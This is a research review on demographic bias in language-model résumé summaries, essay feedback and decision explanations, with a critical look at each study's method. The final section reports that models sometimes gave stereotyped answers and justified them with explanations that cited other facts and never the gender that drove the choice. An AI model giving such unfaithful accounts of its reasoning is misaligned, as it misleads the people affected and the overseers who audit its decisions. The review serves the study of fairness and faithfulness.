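Résumés allow a cleaner test than care records, because a researcher can change the applicant's name without rewriting anything else. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared résumé summaries for Black and White men and women. Six models wrote the summaries, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024. Measures such as length, sentiment and reading ease differed significantly by race in up to 20% of the statistical tests and by gender in up to 3%.

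The 20% is a share of tests, each of which compared averages over many summaries. It doesn't mean that a fifth of applicants got a worse summary, although Seshadri and colleagues draw roughly that conclusion. Their worst results came from résumés in which more than the name had changed. For example, Latoya Williams had mentored at Black Girls Code and Heather Williams at Girls Who Code.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) changed only the name and also measured the noise floor. They conclude that names had little effect on the factual content of summaries but sometimes strongly affected how the models evaluated the applicant.

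### Nearly a million summaries

The researchers started with 1,073 work histories modelled on anonymised real résumés. They described each job with four tasks copied word for word from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. By varying the tasks, they made up to five versions of each history, for a total of 5,118 résumés. They paired each résumé with three real job adverts from Indeed, LinkedIn or ZipRecruiter.

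Every résumé then appeared under eight names, one each for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. The first names came from a pool of 40 per group, but everyone in a racial group had the same surname (Schwartz, Washington, Vazquez or Yang). GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B wrote the summaries. All four models date from 2024 and were fairly small even then, so the results may not apply to the models of late 2026. Each model ran every combination twice, for a total of 5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 982,656 summaries.

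The prompt asked for exactly four sentences. The first three had to describe the applicant's experience using only tasks from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how that experience suited the job. The prompt also told the model not to invent qualifications, and to write "the applicant" and "they" so that a reader could not tell whose résumé it was. The models mostly complied. The researchers removed summaries that broke the rules, along with the other summaries in incomplete sets of eight, which left 928,568.

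This format clearly separates fact from evaluation, but it gives a model less freedom than an ordinary request for a summary. A model that can write as much as it likes, in any order, might show more bias.

### Measuring the noise floor

Each model always output the most likely next word, which in theory gives the same summary every time. In practice, tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic can change one word, which then changes the rest of the summary. The researchers used the two runs under each name to measure how much this happened.

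They scored the fourth sentence of every summary for agency, using the Language Agency Classifier from the research on reference letters. A score near 1 means that the classifier considers the sentence agentic, and a score near 0 means that it considers the sentence communal. For each model, they calculated the difference between the two runs under the same name and found the value that only 5% of these differences exceeded:

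threshold = 95th percentile of |score on run 1 − score on run 2|, same résumé and same name

They then counted how often two *different* names on the same résumé produced a difference above that threshold. If names had no effect, about 5% of name swaps should exceed it too. For Llama, the threshold was 0.227, so a change from 0.40 to 0.55 would count as ordinary variation and one from 0.40 to 0.70 as extreme.

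These are the results for the pair of groups most affected in each model:

| Model | Threshold | Name swaps above threshold | Average difference, reruns | Average difference, name swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.169 | 9.6% | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Llama | 0.227 | 8.8% | 0.036 | 0.063 |
| Qwen | 0.282 | 7.5% | 0.054 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.327 | 5.3% | 0.079 | 0.081 |

Changing the name nearly doubled the number of extreme differences for Gemma and barely affected it for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also measured subjectivity with a program that looks up words in a list, and found a similar pattern.

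The extreme differences occurred in both directions about equally often. When Gemma's summaries for Asian men and White women differed by more than the threshold, the men had the higher agency score in 4.6% of all comparisons and the women in 5.0%. The average scores of the two groups differed by only 0.001, so an auditor who looked only at averages would have found almost no difference.

GPT-4o-mini's agency scores changed by 0.081 on average when the name changed, more than any other model's, but they also changed by 0.079 when the model was rerun with the same name. It therefore appears to be the most stable model when judged by the ratio of the first difference to the second. Gemma has the worst ratio, but its scores moved less in both cases, so an applicant would probably prefer its summary. An auditor should therefore report the size of the differences as well as the ratio.

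### What an extreme pair looks like

In one of the most extreme pairs, Llama assessed the same résumé under two names for a chief executive job. Under an Asian woman's name, it wrote that the experience suited a role where it was crucial to direct staff, work with the board and communicate with stakeholders. Under a Black man's name, it wrote that the experience matched the role in staff management, organisational development and "fiscal accountability". The agency scores were 0.08 for the woman's summary and 0.90 for the man's.

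The second sentence gives the applicant more credit, because the first mostly describes the job. But a gap of 0.82 exaggerates the difference, since directing staff is hardly passive. The classifier is least trustworthy in cases like this one, because searching hundreds of thousands of sentences for the largest gaps also turns up many of the classifier's mistakes.

The two sentences also differ in content, since only the man's mentions finance and only the woman's mentions the board. In a pair from GPT-4o-mini, the Asian woman's summary cited project management and system implementation, while the Black man's cited "user consultation" instead. Her summary had an agency score of 0.97, and his had 0.06. Nghiem and colleagues treat these differences as framing, but they look at least partly like evidence selection.

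### Would another name from the same group do the same?

Unlike a rerun, a name swap changes the model's input. When a model always picks the most likely word, even a trivial edit could easily alter the output more than a rerun does. A difference larger than the variation between reruns therefore shows that the name mattered, but the cause may be the particular letters in the name rather than the race or gender it suggests.

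Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, repeated a published test of medical advice from two sizes of Llama 3.1, changing either the patient's gender or the style of the patient's message. They compared the effects of these changes with the variation between reruns and with the effects of harmless paraphrases that changed a similar amount of text. Fourteen of the 24 effects exceeded the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 were statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

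The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2. The paraphrase test can still detect effects. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether short biographies described professors or nurses, they found a clear gender effect beyond the effect of paraphrasing.

In a separate experiment, Seshadri and colleagues had models rank résumés by how well they matched a job advert. Swapping one White woman's name for another White woman's pushed résumés out of the top results about as often as swapping in a name that suggested a different race or gender did. They did not run this check on summaries.

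Nghiem and colleagues did not swap names within a group either. They found that swaps within a race were less likely to produce extreme differences than swaps between races, and that the difference in length between two names did not matter. They take this as evidence that the models respond to the demographic contrast. But everyone in a racial group had the same surname, so swaps within a race changed one word while swaps between races changed two, and the larger edit may explain the larger effect.

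A better control would replace one Black woman's full name with another's, much as *EQUITRIAGE* does with patients' first names. Another option is to replace random words of the same length, as *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) does with 20 such replacements per case.

### Summaries that were already unstable

When changing the name made an extreme difference, rerunning the same summary usually did too. For each set of eight names, the researchers checked whether any two names' results differed by more than the threshold, and whether any one name's two runs did. Name swaps produced an extreme difference in 22% to 29% of sets, depending on the model and measure. Of those sets, 72% to 88% also had an extreme difference between reruns, about four times the share expected if the two were unrelated.

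The researchers conclude that changing the name mostly adds instability to summaries that were already prone to change. This is plausible, because a résumé that fits a job in several ways gives a model several equally good ways to end the summary, and a small change could affect which one it picks. Summaries of résumés that matched the job less well did tend to be less stable.

However, the method itself creates some of the overlap. Suppose the model writes one odd sentence for Lakisha on her first run. That sentence will differ from the one on her second run, which counts as rerun instability, and from the other seven names' sentences, which counts as name instability. The set then falls into both categories, even if the name had nothing to do with the odd sentence.

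The remaining 12% to 28% look more like real name effects, but some of these sets may have looked stable by luck, because each name had only one rerun. For agency, the largest remainder, 28%, belongs to GPT-4o-mini, whose results varied barely more between names than between reruns, so much of that remainder is probably noise.

Nghiem and colleagues suggest reruns as a cheap warning system and say that a single pair of runs would flag about three-quarters of the risky cases. That figure overstates what an employer could achieve, because it depends on reruns under all eight names and a real applicant has only one. By definition, one rerun of one name exceeds the agency threshold only about 5% of the time, while at least 26% of sets had an extreme name-swap difference in agency, so a single rerun could catch at most about a fifth of those sets. An employer could catch more by running each résumé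 many times or lowering the threshold, without needing to know anyone's race or gender.

### Effects on simulated hiring scores

To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers asked two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, to act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models read either the original résumé, the full summary, or only the summary's evaluative sentence. The experiment covered 5,000 sets of eight names.

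The table shows results for summaries written by Gemma. The range is the highest score in a set minus the lowest. The last column shows how often two names on the same résumé received scores on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6. For example, if five of the eight names pass, 5 × 3 = 15 of the 28 pairs disagree.

| Judge | Text judged | Average range | Any difference | Difference of 2 or more | Pairs with opposite results |
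|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 47.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 57.1% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 40.2% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 27.2% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 43.6% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 32.2% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Judging only the evaluative sentence raised the average range of scores from 0.35 to 0.71 for the Gemma judge and from 0.53 to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Nghiem and colleagues write that the range roughly doubled, which is true for Gemma, but the increase for GPT-4o-mini was 40%. Differences of two or more points became closer to two and a half times as common for both judges, rather than three times as the paper reports.

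The full summary is more relevant to real hiring, since few recruiters would read only the last sentence. Its results are much less worrying. With one judge, the range was slightly smaller than for the original résumé, and with the other it was slightly larger.

Full-summary scores differed by at least two points in 15.2% of the sets whose evaluative sentences varied most in agency (roughly the top tenth), compared with 5.1% of the others. The researchers infer that the evaluative sentence partly overrides the facts before it. But the three factual sentences may also have varied more in those sets. Attaching different evaluative sentences to the same three factual ones would show whether the evaluative sentence has this effect.

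The main weakness of the simulation is that it has no rerun baseline. Eight summaries of one résumé would get somewhat different scores even if all eight had the same name. Suppose a judge ignores names and gives an applicant a 7 nine times out of ten and a 6 otherwise. The chance that eight independent scores are not all the same is:

1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸ ≈ 57%

This happens to match the 57.1% for GPT-4o-mini in the table. Such a judge would never produce a two-point difference, so this example cannot explain the larger disagreements, but larger random variation might.

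GPT-4o-mini's summaries suggest that noise explains much of the result. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the evaluative sentences, the average range was 0.80, wider than for Gemma's sentences. Yet name swaps had changed its wording barely more than reruns had, so a wide range of scores does not show that the names caused it.

The one benefit of the summaries was that they narrowed the gap in scores between groups. When GPT-4o-mini judged the original résumés, Black and Hispanic women got the highest average scores and White men the lowest, a gap of about 0.17 points. With full summaries, the gap between the highest and lowest groups fell to 0.02. The simplest explanation is that the judge could see the name on the résumé but not in the summary. Huijzer and Chen also saw preferences between groups almost disappear when they masked their summaries.

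No people took part in the simulation, and human recruiters might respond to other differences. Seshadri and colleagues asked six recruitment professionals to choose between pairs of summaries, 200 pairs in all. In some pairs, only one summary included figures for the candidate's achievements. Four of the six preferred summaries with figures and one preferred summaries without them. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that recruiters care which facts a summary includes.

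### Symmetric instability: discrimination or arbitrariness?

Nghiem and colleagues use the term *symmetric instability* for cases where changing the name changes the result but no group consistently gains or loses. One way to picture it is to split a score into parts:

score = effect of the record + effect of the group + effect of this name on this record + rerun noise

Directional bias is the second part, and symmetric instability is the third. If Washington scores one point lower than Walsh on 100 résumés, one point higher on another 100 and the same on the other 800, the average gap is zero, but the name has affected the scores of 200 of the 1,000 résumés. A New York bias audit, which compares the success rates of whole groups, could give this evaluator a perfect impact ratio.

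There is a good argument for calling this discrimination. An applicant named Washington who lost an interview because of her name is not helped when another Washington gains one. A company that rejected a Black applicant because of her race could not excuse this by showing that it had also rejected a White applicant because of his. The researchers add that the results violate counterfactual fairness, the standard that Rickman applied to care records, because the name alone changes the score.

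The opposing argument is that the score differences may have nothing to do with race. If changing Lakisha to Tamika moves the score as much as changing Lakisha to Emily, the evaluator is reacting to an irrelevant detail rather than to race. The applicant could still legitimately complain that the evaluator is unreliable, but so could a White applicant. Settling the disagreement largely depends on comparing name swaps within a racial group with swaps between groups, which nobody has done for these summaries. For now, arbitrariness seems the better description, because the differences have no consistent direction and mostly occur where reruns also differ.

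*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that arbitrariness can itself become discriminatory if some groups get more of it. In an example from *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), retraining a model with a different random seed could change whether it classed a comment as toxic for about 30% of comments that mentioned Christianity and 68% of those that mentioned Muslims. The differences between groups are much smaller in the résumé summaries. With Gemma, about 8.9% of the swaps involving Hispanic women's names were extreme, compared with 8.0% of those involving Black men's names. Every Hispanic applicant had the surname Vazquez, so that difference may be due more to that one surname than to Hispanic names in general.

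The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite real consumer complaints in styles that suggested different ages, incomes, education levels and places. Three systems, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, then decided what remedy each complainant should get. The share of complainants offered money differed between groups by at most 0.5 percentage points, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

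Priest then had every complaint rewritten in one standard style before the decision. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-class gap by 87%, but it did not make decisions about individual complaints more stable. Correcting for group differences can even make individual results more arbitrary, according to *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023). Priest recommends that auditors report group gaps and individual instability separately, which would also suit audits of write-ups.

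The harm from symmetric instability depends partly on whether it repeatedly affects the same person. If Washington's name hurts her with one employer and helps her with the next, the effects may roughly cancel over a long job search. If many employers use the same model and her name hurts her each time, she could repeatedly lose interviews because of it. Nghiem and colleagues ran every résumé against three job adverts, so their data could show whether the same name tends to do worse on all three.

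### Which tasks did the summaries mention?

The study's most important gap is that the researchers did not track which individual facts each summary mentioned. They found that factual content was stable using two broader measures, and neither is good at detecting differences in which facts a summary includes.

One was a program called MiniCheck, which estimates whether the résumé supports a sentence. The first three sentences mostly scored well under every name. One of the researchers checked 50 low-scoring sentences by hand and judged that 40 were fair paraphrases and only 3 contained invented details. This is good evidence that the summaries were accurate. But a summary can be accurate whichever tasks it mentions, just as the write-ups about Walsh's promotion and Washington's employment gap were both true.

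The other measure used a classifier to sort each sentence into one of four types of work: analytical, managerial, operational or social. The share of sentences in any category differed between names by at most 1.5 percentage points. However, the researchers had given every job one task from each category, so a model could swap one managerial task for another without changing these shares.

One of their sample résumés belongs to a software developer named Carson Schwartz, whose three jobs give him twelve tasks. In one job he coordinated the installation of software, and in another he supervised programmers or led projects. The classifier would probably count both tasks as managerial. If his summary mentioned the programmers and the summary of the same résumé under the name Washington mentioned the installation, a recruiter might see only Schwartz as a leader, but the classifier would not detect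 the difference.

There are signs that the factual sentences did change. The researchers measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number that appear in either. Changing the name reduced the overlap more than a rerun did, and in all four models the extra reduction was slightly larger for the third sentence, which is factual, than for the fourth, which is evaluative. For Qwen, the extra reduction was 0.070 for the third sentence and 0.050 for the fourth. The new words might be synonyms or might describe a different task, and word overlap cannot distinguish the two. The researchers measured agency and subjectivity only in the fourth sentence, so their conclusion that the instability comes mainly from evaluative language partly reflects which sentence they measured.

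The missing analysis would be fairly easy, because the researchers have released their data and the prompt gives every task a number. An auditor could calculate a mention-rate gap for each task. Since the other differences mostly had no consistent direction, the auditor should also count how often a task is mentioned under one name but not another, and compare that with how often it is left out on a rerun with the same name.

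Even this would be a mild test of evidence selection. The résumés list ordinary duties, with no prizes or dismissals, so a model had little opportunity to emphasise one person's successes and another's failures. A tougher test would add a promotion and an employment gap to every résumé and count how often the summaries mention each.

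## Feedback on identical student essays

A school essay gives a model plenty to praise and criticise, unlike the résumés in the last experiment. Nobody comments on every sentence, so whoever writes the feedback has to choose what to mention, and students will probably revise only the parts that got a comment.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

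Each model commented on each essay 13 times, for a total of 31,200 sets of comments. One prompt gave no information about the student. The other 12 each added a sentence describing the student as Black, Hispanic, Asian, White, female, male, motivated, unmotivated, above or below the academic standards of the class, an English language learner, or having a learning disability.

A sentence like "The student is Black" identifies a student's race much more explicitly than a name does. The prompt also asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which practically invites a model to use whatever it has been told. The experiment therefore tests how models personalise feedback when the prompt labels the student.

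### How Marked Words works

The letter studies mostly started with lists of agentic or communal words. Tan and colleagues instead used Marked Words, a method that Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) introduced in *Marked Personas* to find the words that distinguish texts about one group from texts about another. The name comes from linguistics, where a "marked" group is one that people tend to mention, as when American writers specify that someone is Black but rarely that someone is White.

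Cheng and colleagues had good reason to avoid a fixed word list. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people and counted words from an existing list of stereotypes about Black people. GPT-3.5 used more of those words for White characters than for Black ones. The list included "tall" and "athletic" but missed patterns such as the "strength and resilience" in GPT-4's description of a Black woman.

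Comparing raw word frequencies doesn't work well either, as Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed in *Fightin' Words*, a study of speeches in the US Senate. In debates on abortion, the odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but for "April" they were 7.4 times those of a Democrat. Rare words produce the most extreme ratios because a few chance uses can multiply the ratio.

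Their solution, the *weighted log-odds ratio*, takes account of how much evidence there is for each word. Suppose a word appears *y*₁ times among the *n*₁ words of one set of texts and *y*₂ times among the *n*₂ words of another. The formula is:

δ = ln[(*y*₁ + α) ÷ (*n*₁ + α₀ − *y*₁ − α)] − ln[(*y*₂ + α) ÷ (*n*₂ + α₀ − *y*₂ − α)]

variance of δ ≈ 1 ÷ (*y*₁ + α) + 1 ÷ (*y*₂ + α)

*z* = δ ÷ √variance

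The α terms are the *prior*, a starting assumption that both sets use each word equally often. In effect, the researcher adds α₀ words of imaginary text to each set, and α is the number of times the word appears in that text:

α = α₀ × (the word's share of some background text)

Monroe and colleagues took the background shares from Senate speeches on many topics, while Tan and colleagues took them from the two sets of feedback combined. A larger α₀ pulls the estimates closer to zero, so a word needs more evidence to stand out.

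Here is a made-up example with 100,000 words of feedback under each label and a prior of 10,000 words:

| Word | Uses under label 1 | Uses under label 2 | Raw ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 600 | 400 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| heroic | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.6 |
| lyrical | 3 | 0 | Infinite | 1.2 |

Ranking the words by raw ratio would put "lyrical" first and "great" last. The *z*-scores reverse the order, and only "great" passes the usual threshold of 1.96. The other two differences could easily be due to chance, since a single set of comments could contain all six uses of "heroic". The prior also keeps the result for "lyrical" finite.

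Tan and colleagues kept words that passed this threshold and appeared at least 30 times. They removed words tied to the essay topics, such as "alien" and "principal", merged near-synonyms, and required a word to be significant in more than one model. They then took the 20 highest-scoring words for each label.

### Different comments on the same essay

These are some of the words whose frequency changed with the label:

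| Label | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument |
| Asian | White | respect, education, academic, polished | evidence, claim, unclear, counterargument |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy, appreciate | explain, claim, detail, data |
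| English learner | No label | spelling, tense, apostrophe, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
| Learning disability | No label | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | reasoning, analysis, vague, specific |
| Below standards | Above standards | spelling, error, unclear, correct | compelling, nuanced, potential, depth |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, love, interesting, great | nuanced, clarity, structure, strengthen |

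For several groups, the models' feedback focused less on the essay's argument. Students labeled White were more often told that a claim needed evidence. Students labeled Black got more praise and more encouragement to write about personal experience, and students labeled Hispanic got more comments about English. Feedback to girls was more affectionate, and in one comment to a girl, GPT-3.5 wrote about the benefits of community service for "girls like us".

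The wording also changed. GPT-4o told a student labelled Hispanic that capitalising "I" would keep the writing formal and correct in English, but told a student labelled Asian that the same correction would show "self-respect and attention to detail".

Tan and colleagues conclude that the models also assumed Black students had weak English, but their word lists don't support this very well. "Polished" was more common under the Black label than under the White label, but "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were all less common. The assumption is much easier to see in the feedback for Hispanic students.

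Word frequencies also give only indirect evidence about which faults the models mentioned. Log-odds compare shares of the text, so extra praise lowers the share of every other word, even if a model makes as many criticisms as before. An auditor could measure mentions directly, because each comment came with the passage it referred to. For example, they could pick a paragraph with an unsupported claim and calculate the mention-rate gap for that fault.

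### Why kinder feedback can be worse

Human evaluators also withhold criticism. In *The Feedback Withholding Bias*, Croft (2011) had participants highlight good and bad writing in essays attributed to White or minority students. In the second of two studies, the Black and White authors received equivalent overall evaluations and equal amounts of positive feedback, but the Black author received less negative feedback. The bias was strongest among participants who worried about appearing prejudiced but had little personal motivation to avoid prejudice.

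Harber, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias*, gave public-school teachers a deliberately poor essay. According to Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*, the teachers praised it more and criticised it less if they thought a minority student had written it. They showed this bias toward supposedly Latino students regardless of how much support they had from colleagues and administrators, but toward supposedly Black students only if they lacked that support.

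A language model may have learned the pattern from human writing, even though it has no reputation to protect. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models are picking up human biases. That is plausible, but an experiment on the models' outputs can't show where the pattern came from.

A student can't fix a fault nobody mentions. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) argue in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* that praise for mediocre work can also suggest that the teacher expects little. In two of their field experiments, seventh-graders received critical feedback on an essay. For some of them, the teacher added that the criticism reflected high standards and a belief that the student could meet them. This made students more likely to revise in one experiment and improved their final drafts in the other, with generally larger effects for Black students. In earlier laboratory research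 that Yeager and colleagues describe, putting praise before criticism did not improve Black students' responses.

A sentiment score would therefore make some groups look better treated when they had received less useful feedback. Suppose one student gets four compliments and one criticism, and another gets one compliment and four criticisms of the same essay. Subtracting criticisms from compliments gives +3 for the first student and −3 for the second, even though the second was told about four things to improve and the first only one. An auditor should count praise and specific criticism separately. Croft makes the same point about Harber's earlier studies, which combined the two in a single score and so could not distinguish extra praise from missing criticism.

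Less criticism isn't always worse, though. Tan described the feedback the models gave without any label as rather discouraging and focused on corrections, and a thirteen-year-old may learn more from two useful comments than from a dozen about spelling. No students received the comments in Tan and colleagues' experiment, so the claim that the differences would hold students back rests on the research with human teachers.

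### How reliable are the word lists?

Tan and colleagues measured the size of the changes by calculating what percentage of the words in each set of feedback came from a label's top 20, leaving out common function words and words tied to the topic. Without a label, 1.04% of the words came from the Black list. Adding the Black label raised this by 1.87 percentage points, and adding the White label raised it by 0.35. Mentioning any race seems to prompt some talk about identity, so the fairest estimate of the effect of saying "Black" rather than "White" is the difference between the two increases, about 1.5 points.

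However, the researchers appear to have chosen the 20 words from the same feedback in which they measured the words' frequency, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose a label made no difference, and the models used each of 1,000 words about 200 times under either label. The 20 words with the largest difference in favour of one label would still be about 27% more common there, because they were selected for that difference. Choosing the words from half of the essays and testing them on the other half would avoid this.

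Word selection probably doesn't explain the result for Black students, because words from their list were about twice as common under the Black label as under the White one. Requiring a word to be significant in more than one model also removes many flukes. The gender result is less secure, since words from the female list made up about 6.7% of the feedback for girls and 5.7% for boys, a relative difference of only 16%.

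The lists also depended on the assignment. When Tan and colleagues analysed the community-service letters and the Mars essays separately, the top words for learning needs and motivation overlapped by 63% to 72% between the two, but those for race and gender overlapped by only 24% to 38%.

Tan and colleagues point out that they counted only exact matches and that many of the other words were near-synonyms. Even so, some of the vocabulary probably reflects the topics. A letter about community service easily prompts a model to mention "responsibility" and "peers", and a third assignment might produce another list. The broader finding, more praise and fewer comments about evidence, may well carry over to other essays. To check, a researcher could define those two kinds of comment in advance and count them in feedback on a new assignment.

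### Names, backgrounds and writing style

Teachers rarely tell an AI system a student's race, so Tan and colleagues also tested names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily without labels. Black names increased the use of words from the list for Black students, and names that were not White or not male slightly increased words from the lists for students with learning disabilities and unmotivated students. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of explicit labels, and often noisy. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) similarly found that models' descriptions of people contained fewer stereotypes when the prompt used names instead of explicit labels.

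The large effects therefore apply mainly to systems that know a student's race, gender or learning needs. Such systems are plausible, since learning platforms often hold detailed student records and companies advertise personalised feedback. But it would be a mistake to use the label results to predict what happens when a teacher pastes in an essay with a name at the top.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 other student essays. Their prompts described the author as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. They converted each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how much the feedback for John and Emily differed.

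GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B gave John and Emily significantly different feedback, with effects of 0.20, 0.62 and 1.19 standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models did not. Rerunning 300 unchanged essays produced almost no comparable difference in any model, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the effects.

It is harder to say what the difference was. The method would also register a greeting such as "Hi Emily", and the paper doesn't describe removing names from the feedback first. Du and colleagues report that boys got more suggestions and girls got more orders, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". But in GPT-4o mini's feedback, the rate of phrases that support a student's autonomy was only slightly higher for boys (28.0) than for girls (27.1). The sample also came from the feedback that differed most.

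The researchers also swapped gendered words inside the essays, such as changing "Cowboys" to "Cowgirls". All six models' feedback changed significantly when male words became female, and no model's feedback changed consistently when female words became male. The asymmetry is curious, but the swaps change the essay itself, and feedback on an essay about cowgirls will naturally mention cowgirls.

A model may also infer a writer's demographics from the essay alone. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o inferred the writer's gender with about 86% to 96% accuracy, and whether English was the writer's first language with 75% to 87% accuracy, not counting cases where it answered "uncertain". For some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.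 This doesn't prove that recognising them caused the errors, because an essay with many signs of a second language is easier to identify and might be harder to score fairly for other reasons.

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 essay questions and then rewrote them with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, keeping the content the same. Llama 3.3 70B took off an average of 1.35 points out of 10 for the changed phrasing, and Qwen 2.5 72B took off 0.90, although the prompt told both to ignore grammar and style. The deductions for informal language were even larger. The penalty largely disappeared in mathematics and programming. The essay sample is small, and a persuasive essay may lose some force when its phrasing changes, but the models clearly didn't follow the instruction.

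### Which adaptations are good teaching?

Teachers routinely adapt their feedback to students, and Tan and colleagues accept that a model that does so may be better than one that treats every student alike. They object to unexamined adaptation based on stereotypes. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, adds that a teacher knows the student and decides case by case, while the models applied the same pattern to everyone with a given label.

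A learning need can justify some differences in feedback because it can give a teacher relevant information that isn't in the essay. A student who is still learning English may need an explanation of a tense that other students would only need to see corrected. A student with a reading difficulty may benefit from short comments. In such cases, the need marks membership in a group but is also a relevant fact in the record, so a difference in feedback isn't automatically biased emphasis.

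But these reasons support changing how the feedback explains a fault or adding help with language, not dropping comments about reasoning, since English learners also have to learn to argue. A learning disability by itself also doesn't justify asking for a "simpler" essay. The term covers many conditions, and a model given only that label can't determine what kind of help the student needs.

Achievement labels are harder to defend when the model can read the essay. A student's past results might help a teacher decide what to work on first, but they don't make a sentence clearer. Yet Tan and colleagues found that the labels in the prompt often had about ten times as much effect on the feedback's language as the student's actual characteristics or the essay's quality. A label for low motivation could justify a warmer tone, but probably not lower standards.

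A student's race or gender doesn't indicate whether a paragraph needs evidence, so it can't justify criticising the same paragraph for one student and not another. Supporters of culturally responsive teaching would reply that acknowledging students' identities can make them more engaged. That can be a good reason to respond to what a student has written about their family or neighbourhood, but such a response depends on the essay and would be appropriate whatever the label. GPT-3.5's suggestion that community service could empower a student and their peers "as young Black leaders" came from the label.

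An auditor could distinguish feedback that was helpfully adapted from feedback that left out criticism by asking experienced teachers to list the main faults in each essay before they see any label. If an essay lacked a counterargument, the evaluator could explain this in simpler English and still pass, but it would fail if it replaced the criticism with a compliment.

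## AI decisions justified by different readings of the same facts

An AI evaluator that rejects a loan application or recommends an interview usually has to give reasons, and most applicants' records contain facts that could support either decision. If an applicant's group influences the decision, the evaluator can still justify it with true statements about the applicant's debts or work history.

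### Weak evidence and stereotyped answers

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Each of their 2,592 questions described two people or groups who differed in one characteristic, such as race, age or religion. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which uses the same questions, explains that each one asks about something its description doesn't state. The researchers added weak evidence about the two people, then swapped it between them. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer. The models sometimes gave the stereotyped answer both times, and in their explanations they treated a detail as important when it fitted the stereotype and as unimportant when it didn't.

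Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a simple example inspired by that research. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. One was 54, intelligent and compassionate, and the other was 26, enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. They asked the question 100 times, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 chose each candidate:

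| Version | 54-year-old | 26-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Older man, younger woman | 26% | 74% |
| Older woman, younger man | 70% | 30% |

Averaged over both versions, GPT-3.5 chose the younger candidate 52% of the time and the woman 72% of the time. Age and personal qualities therefore made very little difference overall. But more than 80% of the explanations cited traits or skills, most cited age, and none cited gender.

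When GPT-3.5 preferred the younger woman, it said in one explanation that nursing involves problem-solving, a skill the question mentioned only for her. When it preferred the older woman, it said in another explanation that she had more life and work experience, although the 54-year-old man had presumably lived just as long. People may shift their hiring criteria in the same way, but the best-known experiment on this did not replicate.

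Counting mentions would largely miss this problem, because the explanations cited age at fairly similar rates in the two versions (62% and 72%). An auditor also needs to record which candidate each explanation said the fact favoured.

Matton and colleagues propose a way to check whether an explanation cites the facts that really mattered. For each fact in a question, they measure how much changing it alters the model's answers, and how often the explanations present it as a reason. They then correlate the two:

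faithfulness = correlation(effect of each fact on the answer, share of explanations citing that fact)

A score near 1 means the explanations mostly cite the facts with the largest effects. In the nursing example, gender has a large effect but is never cited, which lowers the score. The method also found misleading claims about medical evidence in explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the problem isn't limited to questions about social groups.

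### Interview decisions that change with the name

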